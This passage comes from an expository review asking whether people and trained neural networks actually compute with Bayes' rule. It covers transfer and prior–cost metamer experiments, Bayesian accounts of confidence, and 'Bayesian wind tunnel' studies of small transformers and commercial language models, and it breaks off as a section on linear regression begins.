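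Zednik and Jäkel reply to the critics by treating the ideal observer as the starting point of a search for mechanisms. In their example, people sort bars into two overlapping categories by length. The problem has the same form as the lamp task, so the ideal observer switches from one answer to the other at an exact cut-off. People switch gradually, and many favour one of the two answers. A researcher can alter the model to fit this behaviour, then look for an algorithm that would produce it, often by borrowing from the methods that statisticians and computer scientists use to approximate Bayesian inference. The researcher then looks for that algorithm in the brain.

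Zednik and Jäkel admit that researchers often choose their alterations and borrowed algorithms unsystematically. Many successful scientific explanations began this way. But Zednik and Jäkel also admit that different teams may arrive at conflicting explanations, so their strategy needs tests that can rule out candidate algorithms.

### Testing for explicit use of Bayes' rule

Xue and Rahnev want to make the claim about the algorithm precise enough that evidence could show it is false. They count a model as Bayesian only if it explicitly applies Bayes' rule. They rejected broader criteria, such as whether a model represents uncertainty, because many models that nobody considers Bayesian represent uncertainty in some sense.

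The criterion excludes some models that their designers built to be Bayesian. One group uses amortised inference, in which a system learns during training to go straight from the evidence to the answer. In the lamp task, with the switch high one time in five, the correct posterior log odds are

0.5 × reading − 6.9

A learner could find the numbers 0.5 and −6.9 by trial and error and report a perfect posterior for every reading, without containing a separate prior and likelihood or ever combining them. If the switch started to be high half the time, the learner would need further training to change the second number to −5.5.

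Some sampling models fail for a different reason. An observer might remember many past occasions when the meter read about 12 and count how often the switch was high. With enough memories, this fraction approaches the posterior, but the observer only recalls and counts. Other sampling methods multiply a prior by a likelihood at each step and could meet the criterion, which is why Xue and Rahnev say only that "certain" sampling models fail. They say the same about predictive coding, in which a system repeatedly corrects its predictions of its own input. These models can fail the criterion and still be Bayesian at the computational level.

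To test whether people compute with Bayes' rule, a researcher fits models that use the rule and models that don't, and sees which kind predicts behaviour better. If people only judge whether a striped patch of fixed contrast tilts left or right, the two kinds may fit equally well. Xue and Rahnev therefore propose combining four priors, four reward structures and four levels of contrast, which makes 64 conditions.

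The lamp shows why varying all three would help. The ideal cut-off is

11 + (σ²/2) × ln[(p(low) × cost of a false alarm) / (p(high) × cost of a miss)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the meter's noise. If the switch is high one time in five and both errors are equally bad, the cut-off should be 2.8 units above 11. If the noise variance doubles, it should be 5.5 units above. A person who has simply learned to be a bit more reluctant to say "high" when it is rare might move the cut-off by 2.8 in both cases. With one noise level, nobody could tell this person from a Bayesian.

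An observer with a separate cut-off for every condition could match any pattern, but it would need 64 numbers. The explicit-Bayes model needs roughly a dozen, for the four priors, four reward structures and four noise levels. If those few numbers predicted all 64 cut-offs, the separate cut-offs would look like a poor explanation. But an observer that set its cut-off with the formula above, without ever calculating a posterior, would remain a candidate. Xue and Rahnev accept that when two such models produce identical outputs, the hypothesis is neither supported nor rejected until other data separate the models. The result also depends on which models the researcher thought to include.

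### Bayesian transfer

Maloney and Mamassian (2009) pointed out that people could learn to act optimally by trial and error. They showed that a reinforcement learner with a separate look-up table for each condition would appear to weight its prior and evidence correctly without having learned either probability distribution, according to *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020). Maloney and Mamassian suggested looking at what people do immediately after one part of the task changes.

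Suppose an observer practises the lamp task under two conditions. In one, the switch is high one time in five and both errors carry the same penalty, so the best cut-off is 13.8. In the other, the switch is high half the time and a miss carries five times the penalty of a false alarm, so the best cut-off is 7.8. The experimenter then combines the first prior with the second set of penalties and stops giving feedback. An observer that learned the priors and penalties separately can work out the new cut-off, 10.6, before the first trial, but one that learned only the two cut-offs has nothing stored for this combination. Immediately applying known priors and penalties in a new combination is called Bayesian transfer.

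The example also shows that such a test can easily go wrong. An observer that merely averaged its two old cut-offs would choose 10.8, very close to the ideal 10.6. Adding a third practice condition, with equal probabilities and equal penalties, would not rule out every shortcut. The observer could learn to raise its cut-off by 2.8 when "high" is rare and lower it by 3.2 when misses are penalised more heavily. Applying both adjustments to a starting cut-off of 11 gives 10.6. Changing the noise is a better test, because the right adjustment for the prior then changes too.

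Kiryakova and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which transfer succeeded. People learned to locate a target whose position came from a single prior, either narrow or wide, using visual evidence that was either precise or imprecise. After 400 trials, the prior changed, and for the next 200 trials people saw only one kind of evidence. When the other kind returned, without feedback, people immediately weighted it differently than they had under the old prior.

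Kiryakova and colleagues set a harder task. Twenty-six people searched for a hidden octopus on a computer screen, using a cloud of eight dots scattered around its true position. White and black octopuses lived in different places, and the standard deviation of their positions was 1% of the screen's width for one colour and 2.5% for the other. During the first three blocks of 300 trials, the dots had a standard deviation of 0.6% or 3%. In the last two blocks, some clouds had a standard deviation of 6%.

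An ideal observer should give these new clouds less weight. For the octopus with the wider range, the weight on the centre of the cloud should fall from 0.85 at the medium spread to 0.58 at the high spread, and for the other octopus from 0.47 to 0.18. People didn't give the new clouds significantly less weight than the medium ones. In a second experiment, Kiryakova and colleagues told people that one octopus's position varied more than the other's. People then gave the new clouds less weight than the medium ones, but still far too much. In a third experiment, people saw all three kinds of cloud from the start and still gave the less reliable ones too much weight, so the novelty of the clouds can't fully explain the error.

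A person with perfectly good Bayesian machinery and a poor estimate of the prior would look bad in these comparisons. To separate the two problems, Lin, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Are we really Bayesian?*, introduced a transfer score:

transfer score = measured change in weight / change predicted from the person's own prior and noise

A score of 1 means full Bayesian transfer and 0 means none. For example, if someone's weight on the evidence should fall from 0.8 to 0.6 based on their own estimates, but falls only to 0.7, the score is 0.5.

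Participants used five splashes to guess where a coin had landed in a pond. In the first experiment they learned two priors, either in separate blocks or mixed together, and later saw one of those priors with a level of splash noise they had seen only with the other. The average transfer score was 0.59 for people who learned the priors separately and 0.46 for those who learned them together, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger replication, with 159 people, gave medians of 0.52 and 0.50. Transfer was clear in both samples but clearly less than the full amount.

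The second experiment used one prior and introduced a new noise level. For some people, the new level was between two they had already seen, and for others it was higher than both.

| New noise level | Median transfer score, first sample | Median transfer score, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Between two familiar levels | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Higher than any familiar level | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The difference was statistically significant only in the replication, and individual scores varied widely. Many people relied almost entirely on the splashes, which makes their prior hard to estimate and can produce absurd transfer scores. Lin and colleagues excluded the most extreme of these participants and acknowledge that doing so is a weakness.

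Even so, a simple look-up table can't easily explain the pattern, because it should not transfer at all. People didn't improve between the first and last ten trials with the new combination, so they were probably not learning it from their running score. A model that stored remembered coin positions fitted worse than the Bayesian model, as did one that learned a straight-line relationship between the noise and the correct weight. Simulations of the straight-line model also showed no transfer to higher noise.

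The pattern also counts against the explicit-Bayes hypothesis, because an observer that knows how the splashes arise should handle high noise as well as medium noise. Lin and colleagues suggest that people learned an approximate mapping from evidence to posterior, which works less well outside the range of their experience. This is amortised inference, which does not meet Xue and Rahnev's criterion.

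### Switching between priors and costs that require the same behaviour

Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, tested whether people keep track of priors and costs or learn only the behaviour they require. The test uses different pairs of priors and costs that require the same behaviour. These are called prior–cost metamers, by analogy with colour metamers, which are physically different lights that look the same. When the experimenter replaces one pair with the other, people who have learned only the behaviour have no reason to change it, but people who keep track of the prior and costs have to relearn both and will probably make systematic errors until they finish.

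In the lamp task, suppose the switch starts out high one time in five and both errors are equally bad. The experimenter then changes the prior to one half and makes false alarms four times as bad as misses. The best cut-off is 13.8 both before and after these changes, but an observer that adjusts to one change before the other will use a different cut-off in between.

| What the observer has updated after the change | Its cut-off | Share of "high" settings it reports |
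|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.8 | 18% |
| The costs only | 16.5 | 1% |
| The prior only | 11.0 | 69% |
| Both | 13.8 | 18% |

People might learn the new costs at once from an announcement but need many trials to learn the new prior. A Bayesian observer would then almost stop answering "high" and slowly return to its old behaviour. A learner that adjusts its cut-off by trial and error, keeping small changes that reduce its average cost, would stay near 13.8 because no small change would help. The test is unusual because it identifies the Bayesian observer by a temporary drop in performance.

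Sohn and Jazayeri applied the method to two tasks that Bayesian models had explained well. In the first, people judged and reproduced time intervals. *Temporal context calibrates interval timing* (2010) had found that people adjust their timing to the range of intervals they encounter and appear to allow for the reliability of their own measurements. It also noted that a simple curve converting each measurement directly into an estimate would explain the same behaviour. In Sohn and Jazayeri's experiment, behaviour during the change agreed with the Bayesian account, in which people have separate internal models of the prior and the costs.

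The second task was visuomotor rotation, in which a cursor moves at an angle to the person's hand movement and the person has to correct for it. In this task, the change between metamers did not support Bayesian learning. People can therefore behave as a Bayesian model predicts in two tasks but have learned to do so in different ways, so a good fit in one task is weak evidence about the algorithm in another.

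A temporary change in behaviour is better evidence than the absence of one, because a Bayesian observer that happened to relearn the prior and the costs at exactly matching rates would never move its cut-off, as the two effects would cancel. But a sudden change in average rewards might make a trial-and-error learner experiment more, so researchers need to check that errors go in the direction the Bayesian model predicts, not just that they become more frequent. Even a clear result in that direction shows only that the observer stores information about the prior and the costs separately. An observer that added one adjustment for the prior and another for the costs would produce the same numbers as the table.

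Lin and colleagues regard transfer and metamers as complementary tests. In a transfer test, the experimenter presents familiar parts in a new combination, and a Bayesian should adapt immediately. With metamers, the parts change but the best behaviour doesn't, and a Bayesian should be temporarily disturbed. An observer that learned only responses should not adapt immediately in the first case or be disturbed in the second.

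### Carrying a prior into a different task

Experimenters could also change what people have to do with the prior. Suppose people estimate the lengths of bars and learn that the bars are usually about 50 millimetres long, with a standard deviation of 4. If their sensory noise has a standard deviation of 2 for clear bars and 4 for blurred ones, they should give their measurement a weight of 0.8 for clear bars and 0.5 for blurred ones. If they do, they will on average estimate a 58-millimetre bar as 56.4 millimetres long when it is clear and 54 when it is blurred.

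The experimenter then shows two bars and asks which is longer. If people use the same prior, a clear 58-millimetre bar should seem longer than a blurred bar of the same length, and the blurred bar would have to be 62.8 millimetres long to seem equal. For two equal bars shorter than 50 millimetres, the blurred one should seem longer. Someone who had only learned to move a response slider towards the middle would show neither bias, because the comparison doesn't involve a slider.

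This test would rule out habits attached to a particular response, but not a learned curve that converts each measurement into an estimate, because a person could apply the curve to both bars and compare the results. As with transfer to a new pairing of priors and costs, the person could be carrying over something simpler than a prior.

### Confidence

When an observer chooses between two answers, the choice shows only which side of the cut-off the evidence fell on, but a confidence report could reveal much more. The Bayesian confidence hypothesis is that confidence reflects the posterior probability that the chosen answer is correct. Some researchers treat this as a definition, but *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* argues that it should be treated as a testable hypothesis, because people can rate their confidence sensibly without anyone telling them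 what the word means.

The main alternative to the Bayesian explanation is that people judge confidence from the strength of the evidence alone. The two explanations make different predictions when the difficulty of the task changes. Suppose the evidence favours one answer by one standard deviation of noise. The probability of being correct is 0.73 if the task is hard, with a d′ of 1, and 0.95 if it is easy, with a d′ of 3. A Bayesian who knows the difficulty should therefore be much more confident in the easy task, while someone who uses only the strength of the evidence would be equally confident in both.

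*Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, by Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), used information about difficulty in this way. In three experiments, confidence followed the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of being correct. Xue and Rahnev also cite two other studies as support for models that don't use Bayes' rule: a 2022 paper by Locke, Landy and Mamassian, and a 2025 preprint from their own group on choices among several alternatives. They call the findings preliminary.

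In *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* (2026), Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris varied the prior instead. People judged whether a noisy pattern was rotated clockwise or anticlockwise from 45 degrees and rated their confidence as high or low. In some blocks of 120 trials, every orientation within a range was equally likely, and in others only two orientations were possible. A cue told people which kind of block they were in, and they knew the statistics well.

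Suppose sensory noise has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and a pattern appears rotated 2 degrees clockwise. If orientations are spread evenly over a wide range, the probability that it is really clockwise is about 0.66. If the pattern can only be rotated 10 degrees clockwise or 10 degrees anticlockwise, the probability is 0.83. The best answer is "clockwise" in both cases, so the prior should change a person's confidence but not their choice. People's choices closely matched the Bayesian prediction, but their confidence did not seem to depend on the prior, so someone who looked only at the choices would have concluded that these people were Bayesian.

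*Long-term perceptual priors drive confidence bias that favors prior-congruent evidence*, published in December 2025, reports, however, that people were more confident about evidence that agreed with expectations built up over a lifetime. Perhaps people can use an old prior when judging confidence but not one they learned from a cue a few minutes earlier. Long experience may also change how the senses encode a stimulus, so that familiar evidence feels stronger. In that case, people who judged confidence from the strength of the evidence alone would still appear to be using the prior.

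Other work favours the Bayesian account. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, modelled monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots and could then bet on their decisions. The model explained the monkeys' accuracy, predicted their confidence, and reproduced known mismatches between the two, including the hard–easy effect, in which confidence is too high on hard trials and too low on easy ones. An observer that applies Bayes' rule with incomplete knowledge of the task can be badly calibrated, so poor calibration alone is not evidence against the explicit-Bayes hypothesis.

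In *Human visual motion perception shows hallmarks of Bayesian structural inference*, people decided which of four structures best described a pattern of moving objects. They were more confident in answers that were more probable under a Bayesian model. This fits the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, but the model's prior came from each person's own biases, and many other rules also produce more confidence when the evidence is clearer. Changing the difficulty or the prior while holding the evidence constant would be a much stronger test.

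The way people report their answers may also affect which rule they seem to use. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) compared an optimal rule with one based on the size of the sensory signal. Most people seemed to use the optimal rule when they made a decision first and then rated their confidence, but they were about equally likely to use either rule when they reported both at once.

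Gorea, Lisi and Mongillo (2016), in *Confidence Levels During Perceptual Decision-Making Are Discrete*, studied confidence without asking people to rate it. Nine people made two decisions in a row about whether a signal was above or below a reference value. If the first answer was correct, the second signal came from the upper part of the range, and if it was wrong, from the lower part. People knew this, so their confidence in the first answer should have served as a prior for the second. A model with only two or three levels of confidence predicted their second decisions better than a Bayesian model in which confidence varied continuously.

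Evidence against the Bayesian confidence hypothesis is not always evidence against Bayesian computation. *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis* tested people on a choice among three categories. Suppose the posterior probabilities are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 on one trial and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 on another. The hypothesis predicts equal confidence on both trials, because the best answer is equally likely to be correct, but people tend to be more confident on the second, where the runner-up is further behind. The difference between the top two posterior probabilities explained their reports best. An observer could calculate the full posterior with Bayes' rule and then report this difference when asked about confidence.

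For simple perceptual decisions, the experiments that directly manipulate difficulty and prior now favour a non-Bayesian account of confidence reports. They provide less evidence about how people make the decisions themselves, since a person might use one procedure to choose and a cruder one to rate their confidence in the choice.

### Which non-Bayesian learners could pass?

The tests are best at ruling out an observer that learns a separate response rule for each condition. Learners with more internal structure are much harder to rule out.

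| Learner in the lamp task | Familiar prior and costs in a new combination | New noise level | Change between metamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores a cut-off for each condition | Fails at first | Fails at first | Undisturbed |
| Adds fixed adjustments for the prior and the costs | Passes | Fails | Disturbed, like a Bayesian |
| Has learned a mapping from prior, costs, noise and reading to an answer | Passes within the range of its training | Passes within the range of its training | Disturbed, like a Bayesian |
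| Applies Bayes' rule to a prior, likelihood and costs | Passes | Passes | Disturbed, unless it relearns both at matching rates |

The learned mapping is the most serious alternative to explicit Bayesian computation. If it receives an estimate of the current prior and that estimate takes time to change, it will make the same temporary errors as an explicit Bayesian after a switch between metamers. If its training covered many priors, loss functions and noise levels, it will also adapt to new combinations at once. Only conditions well outside its training could distinguish it from an explicit Bayesian, and the wider that training, the more unusual those conditions would have to be. Lin and colleagues found the sort of failure with unfamiliar noise that one would expect from such a learner. But nobody knows the full range of a person's earlier experience, so success on a problem that looks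 unfamiliar may come from a mapping learned long before the experiment.

Some neuroscientists have begun to use metamers to study the brain. Lengyel (2025) proposes finding different stimuli that lead to the same posterior under a particular Bayesian model and checking whether they produce the same neural responses. If the responses differ, either the model is wrong or the neurons carry information besides the posterior. If they match, the neurons may represent the posterior, but it could come from either an amortised mapping or Bayes' rule.

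## How closely do small trained networks match exact Bayesian answers, and what does the match show?

A small network, unlike a person, has no experience beyond its training data. Agarwal and colleagues used this advantage to design tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels". An exact formula gives the correct posterior for each task, so the researchers can check every prediction. The tasks also have far too many hypotheses for a network to memorize the answers.

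### The pairing game

The simplest of these tasks is the game that pairs 20 symbols with 20 partners. If there are V symbols and the network has seen k − 1 pairs, V − k + 1 partners remain, and the best prediction has an uncertainty of

log₂(V − k + 1) bits

With 20 symbols, the uncertainty about a symbol's partner falls in steps from 4.3 bits to 1 bit when two partners are left. Every training batch contained new pairings, but together they covered a negligible share of the 2.4 billion billion possible ones. The network's errors on new pairings were still tiny, so it can't have memorized the answers.

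They don't show that the network has a posterior over all those pairings. After k − 1 pairs, (V − k + 1)! pairings are still possible, and (V − k)! of them match the next symbol with any given unused partner. Each unused partner therefore has probability 1/(V − k + 1), which depends only on how many partners are unused. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the network only has to remember the set of used partners. That set could be called a compressed posterior, like the counter in the coin example, but the network's accuracy doesn't favor that description.

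### Tracking a hidden state

The second task is harder. A hidden Markov model moves at random between hidden states and emits symbols whose probabilities depend on the current state. The lamp would be an example if its switch could move between readings. Suppose it moves one time in ten, and a first reading of 12 has given "high" a posterior of 0.62. Before using the second reading, the observer has to allow for a possible move:

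0.62 × 0.9 + 0.38 × 0.1 = 0.60

If the second reading is also 12, Bayes' rule raises this to 0.71. If the switch couldn't move, the result would be 0.73. The forward algorithm repeats these two steps for every observation.

Agarwal and colleagues used systems with five hidden states and five symbols. They drew new probabilities for every sequence and gave them to the network in a header. Over 20 observations, the length used in training, the uncertainty in the network's predictions differed from the correct value by only 0.000075 bits on average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the correct distribution was about 0.00016 bits. The paper is inconsistent about whether the network had to predict the next symbol or the hidden state itself. If it had to predict the state, training directly rewarded it for producing a posterior.

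This match is more informative than the one in the pairing game, because the correct answer depends on the order of the symbols and on probabilities that change with every sequence. The network has to combine the header with the evidence in nearly the right way. But it doesn't have to carry a belief forward from the first symbol, because a rule that used only the last ten or fifteen symbols would make almost the same predictions. Old observations become less relevant as the hidden state changes, and with probabilities drawn this way, their influence typically shrinks by more than half at each step.

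Small networks can learn to predict from a weighted sum of recent symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a single hidden Markov model with three states. Its attention concentrated on a few recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of the best predictor that takes a weighted sum over the last eight symbols. This network learned only one system, so the result may not carry over to a network that receives a new system each time. But it shows that a network can predict a hidden Markov model well without running the forward algorithm.

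The transformer's structure also limits which algorithms it can run. The forward algorithm computes each update from the previous one, but a transformer can pass a result from one position to later positions only in the next layer. Agarwal and colleagues' network has nine layers, so it would have to combine several updates in parallel to process 20 observations exactly. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained on hidden Markov models as doing a parallel and partial form of Bayesian updating.

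### Longer sequences

Agarwal and colleagues then tested the network on sequences longer than any in training. The average error rose to 0.0125 bits for 30 observations and 0.029 bits for 50, with no jump after the twentieth. They consider this strong evidence for a recursive algorithm that works the same way at every position.

The network's results on longer sequences are good evidence against a calculation that works only for 20 observations. However, a rule that uses only the last ten or fifteen symbols would also keep working on longer sequences. The forward algorithm would stay exact, while the network's error at 50 observations was nearly 400 times its error at 20. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to accumulated numerical drift. Another possible cause is that the network learns a separate vector for each position, and training never reached the later positions.

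A second network, trained without attention in its top two layers, gives a better reason for caution. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 observations, but it rose to 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 bits at 50. Tests on 20 observations alone would not have distinguished the two networks, since both were nearly optimal at that length.

A network that does well on longer inputs may still not be using the correct posterior. *Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers that estimate hidden rates from an unordered list of counts. These transformers have no position markers, so their output depends on the proportion of the list that each value makes up, not on the list's length. If such a network learned to predict coin tosses perfectly from lists of ten, it would treat 14 heads in 20 exactly like 7 heads in 10, and give the next toss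 a 0.667 probability of heads instead of 0.682. The paper describes this as a fractional posterior, in which each observation counts for less than it should. The estimates still improve as the list grows, because the proportions become more accurate.

### Other architectures

The original version of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, from December 2025, compared transformers only with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of feed-forward blocks and receive the whole sequence at once. A later revision added the LSTM and Mamba, which both read one symbol at a time and carry a fixed-size memory. Mamba is the newer design, and its memory updates depend more flexibly on the input. The revision also added a recall task, in which the network sees a list of cue-target pairs and must then give the target for a particular cue.

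| Architecture | Pairing game, error in bits | Hidden Markov models, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | At chance |

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying beliefs through random changes, and retrieving information by its content. In their view, transformers have all three, Mamba has the first two, LSTMs have only the first, and MLPs have none. The LSTM's success in the pairing game fits the simpler explanation of that task, since a fixed-size memory can easily hold the set of used partners.

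The transformer's error on hidden Markov models in this table is more than 600 times the 0.000075 bits reported for the main network, even though the two networks have almost the same number of weights. If details of the set-up can matter that much, a difference of 0.025 bits between a transformer and Mamba is weak evidence about what either architecture can do. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their results show what each architecture achieved under standard training and don't establish its limits.

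### Choosing between kinds of rule

In these tasks, the kind of rule is never uncertain. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) made that uncertain too. Half of its sequences used a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number on a 16-number dial. The other half used a one-to-one mapping drawn at random from all 16! possibilities.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The first pair favours neither hypothesis, because every pair fits some rotation. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair determines the second partner completely. If the pairing is random, that partner has only a 1 in 15 chance of appearing. After k pairs that all fit the same rotation, the Bayes factor is therefore

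(n − 1)! / (n − k)!

| Pairs that fit one rotation (n = 16) | Bayes factor for rotation | Bits of evidence | Posterior for rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 15 | 3.9 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 210 | 7.7 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2,730 | 11.4 | 0.9996 |
| 5 | 32,760 | 15.0 | 0.99997 |

After three such pairs, the best prediction for the next partner has an uncertainty of about 0.06 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for an observer that considers only random pairings.

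A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task fairly well when the inputs were ordinary numbers, with an average error of 0.12 bits. One with 25 million weights reduced the error to 0.008 bits. Dalal and colleagues also calculated the probability of a rotation that each prediction implied. If 13 partners remain and the network gives the rotation's answer a probability of 0.90, the implied probability is

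(0.90 − 1/13) / (1 − 1/13) = 0.89

For the smaller network, these values differed from the correct posterior by 0.04 on average. Because they come from the output, they don't show that the network contains a separate probability for each kind of rule.

### What happens when the symbols change their meaning

Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols. They scrambled the symbols anew for every sequence and gave their order around the dial in a header. Every rotation of the old dial corresponds to one rotation of the new dial, so exact Bayesian inference has the same number of hypotheses and the same Bayes factors. An ideal observer that read the header would do just as well as before, so any difference in performance between the two versions has to come from how networks find the answer.

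The difference was very large. When the symbols changed meaning in every sequence, the average error was 1.28 bits. The network learned to rule out used partners but not to recognize rotations, so it behaved roughly like an ideal observer whose prior gives rotations zero probability. Increasing its size to 316 million weights reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. Training a 25-million-weight network more than three times as long didn't help. Scrambling or removing the header made no difference, so the network was evidently not using it.

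When each arbitrary symbol kept the same meaning throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the symbols themselves were not the problem. A network trained only to translate symbols into numbers reached 100% accuracy, which rules out reading the header as the problem. But a network that had to translate a symbol, add a number and translate back was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The most likely explanation is that with stable symbols, training builds addition for those particular symbols into the weights, and the network can't apply it to symbols whose meaning it has just learned from the header.

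Dalal and colleagues trained a new network for each version, so the comparison shows what training readily finds, as Reith and Wandell's scrambled stripes did. It is only indirect evidence about the algorithm in the network that succeeded. They also took a network trained on ordinary numbers and tested it with the changing symbols, where its error was 1.42 bits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an exact Bayesian model given data only on ordinary numbers would also have had no basis for predicting that the symbols would change.

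Agarwal and colleagues had tried a milder relabelling. They renumbered the states of each hidden Markov model and found that the errors stayed the same. But they had drawn the probabilities in a way that treats all states alike, so a renumbered model is another model of the kind used in training, and any network that did well on new models would have passed.

Networks could still recognise some rules when the symbols were relabelled in every sequence. One such rule is an involution, which pairs symbols so that if A's partner is B, B's partner is A. Networks distinguishing involutions from random pairings had an error of 0.011 bits with numbers and 0.009 bits with changing symbols. They could also tell involutions from rules that link symbols in cycles of three, even though neither kind is a special case of the other.

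These successes rule out any explanation that depends on fixed meanings, but they don't rule out a simple alternative to Bayesian inference. If the current symbol has already appeared as a partner, the network could copy the symbol it was paired with, and a little calibration would then make the probabilities nearly correct. Attention is well suited to this kind of lookup. Dalal and colleagues suggest that the lookup explains the result, though they haven't looked for it inside the network.

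Their networks also failed on rules that multiply by one number and add another. The error was about 1.1 bits, even with ordinary numbers and 25 million weights. An ideal observer starts to favour such a rule after three consistent pairs. The researchers didn't try the longer training and gradual introduction that had helped with rotations, so the limit may not be permanent. But success in these experiments depended on how hard the pattern was to detect, which the Bayesian description leaves out.

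### Language models on the same task

Dalal and colleagues gave the involution task to five commercial language models, all since superseded. Their predictions became more certain as evidence accumulated, and their implied probabilities of an involution moved in the right direction. GPT-4o's average error was 0.60 bits, about 55 times that of the small network trained on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was slightly smaller, at 0.55 bits, but its implied probability of an involution was off by 0.50 on average, so it barely distinguished the two kinds of rule.

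Much of this gap may come from the prompt and the measurements rather than from how well the models reason. The researchers told the models only that the function was one-to-one on the numbers from 0 to 15, not that half the functions were involutions, so the models had no access to the prior used to compute the "correct" answers. The measurements were also rough, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most probable answers, and the researchers estimated each distribution for the other companies' models from 20 samples. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like.

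### What beliefs do a network's predictions imply?

Observers with very different beliefs can make the same prediction. For example, an observer that is certain a coin is fair and one that considers every bias equally likely both give the first toss a 0.5 probability of landing heads. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, tell such observers apart by letting the network continue the sequence itself. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, draws a toss from the network's prediction, adds it to the sequence and repeats this many times. It then records the proportion of heads and starts again.

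If the network assigns all its probability to a fair coin, the proportions of heads in its continuations will cluster around 0.5. If it assigns equal probability to every bias, they will spread evenly between 0 and 1. Continuations of an empty sequence recover the network's implied prior, and continuations of some real tosses recover its implied posterior. Aswadi and colleagues tested a transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, the correct posterior has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the proportions from the network's continuations closely followed it. The implied prior was close to the uniform distribution used in training.

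Aswadi and colleagues take the agreement of both distributions as a sign that the network encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. That reasonably describes the network's behaviour, but the counter and the error corrector from the coin example would generate the same continuations with the same probabilities without storing a probability for each bias. The method therefore recovers the beliefs implied by the network's predictions, but not the algorithm that produced those predictions.

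Predictive Monte Carlo can also give results that are hard to interpret. In another experiment, the network learned to fit lines to data, but all its training examples came from eight lines (in several dimensions). The implied prior was concentrated near those eight. When the researchers gave the network data from new lines, the implied posterior matched neither an observer that knows only the eight lines nor one that allows for all lines. The network's actual posterior may have differed from both, or the method may have failed. The method requires the network to treat the order of observations as irrelevant, at least in the long run, and Aswadi and colleagues haven't verified this for their networks.

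### Predicting a network's mistakes

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) uses the Bayesian predictor to forecast what a trained network will do in situations its training didn't cover. The predictor has access to the process that generates the training sequences, including the prior, but not to the particular probabilities behind the current sequence.

In one task, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently. After training, Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols so that the values no longer changed independently. The Bayesian predictor kept assuming independence, so it never fully recovered. In the harder of two versions, its loss after 1,024 symbols was still 2.30 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the true probabilities, and the transformer's was 2.31 bits higher.

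Agreement on scrambled sequences is more informative than agreement on ordinary test sequences, because the proof that training favours the posterior predictive doesn't cover the scrambled ones. A network could have matched the optimum in training and still made quite different mistakes on scrambled sequences.

Three further tests gave similar results:

- When the probabilities changed in the middle of a sequence, the Bayesian calculation implied that changing them for both values would cost twice as much as changing them for one. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits and the measured loss was 0.350.
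- When a symbol appeared for the first time, the networks used what other symbols had revealed about shared preferences, and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Where training sequences had no shared preferences, the network's predictions were almost uniform.
- Knowing the order of earlier symbols, and not just their frequencies, should help only in some kinds of sequence. In one of these, it improved the Bayesian predictions by 0.262 bits and the transformer's by 0.263.

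Feder and Urbanke also trained networks on sequences in which the symbols' meanings changed from one sequence to the next, without a header. The network had to infer which symbols belonged together from how they followed one another. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer networks lost about 0.14 bits per symbol compared with a predictor given the true probabilities, slightly more than the 0.124 bits lost by a Bayesian predictor that does not use the pairs. Networks with eight layers and more training lost 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 bits of the full Bayesian predictor. Networks can therefore learn to handle changing meanings in some cases, and the failure with rotations probably had more to do with the arithmetic.

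Feder and Urbanke caution, "Agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation." They point out that any predictor that treats the two values separately and in the same way would show the doubled penalty when both change. They suggest that attention might collect the relevant counts and feed-forward blocks might use a formula learned in training to turn them into a forecast. Such a network could make the same mistakes as the Bayesian predictor without representing a posterior.

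## What is learned by comparing a network with several candidate algorithms?

A network can match the Bayesian predictor, and even make the same mistakes, without computing a posterior. One way to narrow down which algorithm it runs is to calculate what each candidate would predict and see which comes closest to the network's predictions. Linear regression suits this approach because statisticians already know many ways to fit a linear model.

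In these experiments, each prompt gives a network several examples of an input x and an output y, followed by a new input whose output it has to predict. The outputs follow y = wx, sometimes with noise. The weight w changes from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it in context. Researchers usually make x and w lists of 8 or 20 numbers, but the candidates are easier to understand when both are single numbers:

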